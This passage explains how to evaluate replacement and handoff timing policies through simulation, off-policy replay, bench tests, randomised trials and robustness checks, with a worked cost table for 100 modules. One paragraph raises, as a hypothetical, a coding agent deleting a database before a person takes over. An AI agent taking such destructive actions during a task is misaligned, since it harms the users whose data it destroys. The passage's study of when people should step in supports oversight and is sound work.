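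A simulation can run every policy on the same failure times, as Ganesaraman and Kulkarni did, so that luck doesn't favour one of them. But the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. If its designer assumes a steeply rising hazard, early replacement will look good even if real components don't wear out. The study of retraining policies, for example, relied on assumed rates of decline. Simulations produce censored lifetimes too, since some components are still working when the run ends. In their work on systems of several parts, Koutas and Straub leave these lifetimes out and extend each run until the cost per hour settles.

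A replay applies a new policy to the records of an old one. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, call this off-policy evaluation and extend it to records of decisions made by fixed rules. The standard method requires that the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take, a condition that *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) calls common support. Records from a 30-hour schedule can show how many modules would have failed under a 20-hour schedule, but not how many would have failed under a 45-hour schedule.

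Handoffs are harder to replay. A log of a coding agent's session contains what the agent did after an error. If a person had taken over, the files, the next commands and the later errors would all have been different. A replay can show that a policy would have requested a handoff ten minutes before the agent deleted a database, but not whether the person would have noticed the danger, made another mistake or handed the task back too soon. The study of taking tasks back from agents therefore used real logs to test error predictions, but a simulation to estimate the benefit of switching.

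Comparing past cases in which someone did and didn't take over is not enough to test a timing policy, because people tend to step in when a task is going badly, so the handoffs may appear to cause the poor results. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) addresses a similar problem by learning from past records how maintenance affects different machines. It notes that nobody observes how the same machine would have fared with more or less maintenance.

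For some components, an operator can test the timing of a replacement by keeping the old component running in isolation to see when it fails. A serving process can receive copies of real requests after its replacement has taken over, while the operator discards its answers. A camera can be run on a test bench. In the earlier example, running 20 of the removed modules to 100 hours on a bench would help distinguish the two hazards without any failures in service. The bench has to reproduce the heat, vibration and load of real use, or the modules will seem to last longer than they would in service. The method is less suitable for agents because they need a copy of the whole environment to act on.

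Randomising replacement times is the most direct way to test a timing policy. The operator randomly assigns some modules to be replaced at 30 hours and others at 60, so that the two groups differ only in the schedule. A system could also randomly request a handoff at one of two levels of risk, and the comparison would include everything the person did afterwards. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni's algorithm sometimes tries a random interval, but does so less often as it learns. In a simulation with 12 possible intervals, it chose the best one most of the time within the first 50 rounds. Most trials are too small to test for rare disasters, since even 300 components without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

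### When it is acceptable to wait longer on purpose

A trial that delays replacement exposes someone to a risk that earlier action might have removed. Such a trial is easiest to justify when a failure costs only money and the operator pays. Letting some copies of a serving process run for an extra week harms nobody if identical copies can take over within seconds.

A trial that could hurt people should be run only if there is real doubt about which timing is safer, a bench test or simulator could not give the same answer, and a fallback can prevent the harm if the component fails during the extra time. Doubt about timing is common because acting early has its own risks. No trial should let the latest safe moment pass to see what happens. Researchers should use a driving simulator to study how drivers cope with a warning that comes too late.

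The people at risk should know about the trial and be able to refuse. Pedestrians can't refuse, so a trial on public roads needs approval from someone who represents their interests, and the delay must not add noticeably to their risk. The operator should also decide in advance how many failures will end the trial. In the example with 20 modules, the fifth failure settles the question, so there is no reason to continue after it.

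### Checking a policy against wrong estimates

No trial removes all uncertainty, so the operator also needs to know how much a wrong estimate would cost. *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) finds the best policy for one lifetime distribution, applies it to components that follow another, and compares the cost with the best that was possible. Chan and colleagues test their replacement ages in a similar way. An operator can do the same in five steps:

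1. List the hazards that fit the records, including at least one that doesn't rise with age, and the lowest and highest plausible costs of a failure. If an attacker could react to the schedule, let the hazard depend on it.
2. Find the best policy for each combination, and its cost per hour.
3. Calculate what the proposed policy would cost in each case, and how far this exceeds the best cost.
4. If the policy relies on forecasts, make them less accurate without making them more optimistic or pessimistic on average, as *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (2026) does at five levels of error.
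5. If the worst result is unacceptable, change the policy or collect data on the estimate responsible for it.

The table applies the third step to the 100 modules, with a failure again costing ten times as much as a planned replacement.

| Replacement age | Extra cost if the hazard is constant | Extra cost if the lifetime is Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 190% | 8% |
| 45 hours | 125% | 0% |
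| 65 hours | 85% | 6% |
| 120 hours | 44% | 41% |
| Never | 0% | 86% |

An operator who considers the two hazards equally likely, and can't learn more, minimizes expected cost by choosing an age of about 65 hours, which differs from the best age under either model alone. *Optimum maintenance strategy under uncertainty in the lifetime distribution* (2015) likewise finds that allowing for uncertainty changes the best age and saves money. An operator who wants to limit the worst case would choose about 120 hours and accept an extra cost of just over 40% under either hazard.

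Errors in the estimated cost of a failure matter much less. With a Weibull lifetime, the 45-hour schedule costs only about 7% more than the best schedule if a failure costs 5 or 20 times as much as a planned replacement, instead of the assumed 10.

Fitting a standard lifetime distribution doesn't remove the uncertainty about the hazard. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a Weibull fit gave better replacement ages than their more flexible method when lifetimes were Weibull, but the flexible method did better at every sample size when the hazard stayed constant at first and rose only later. For the operator of the 100 modules, running 20 of them to 100 hours would therefore be more useful than estimating the failure cost more exactly.
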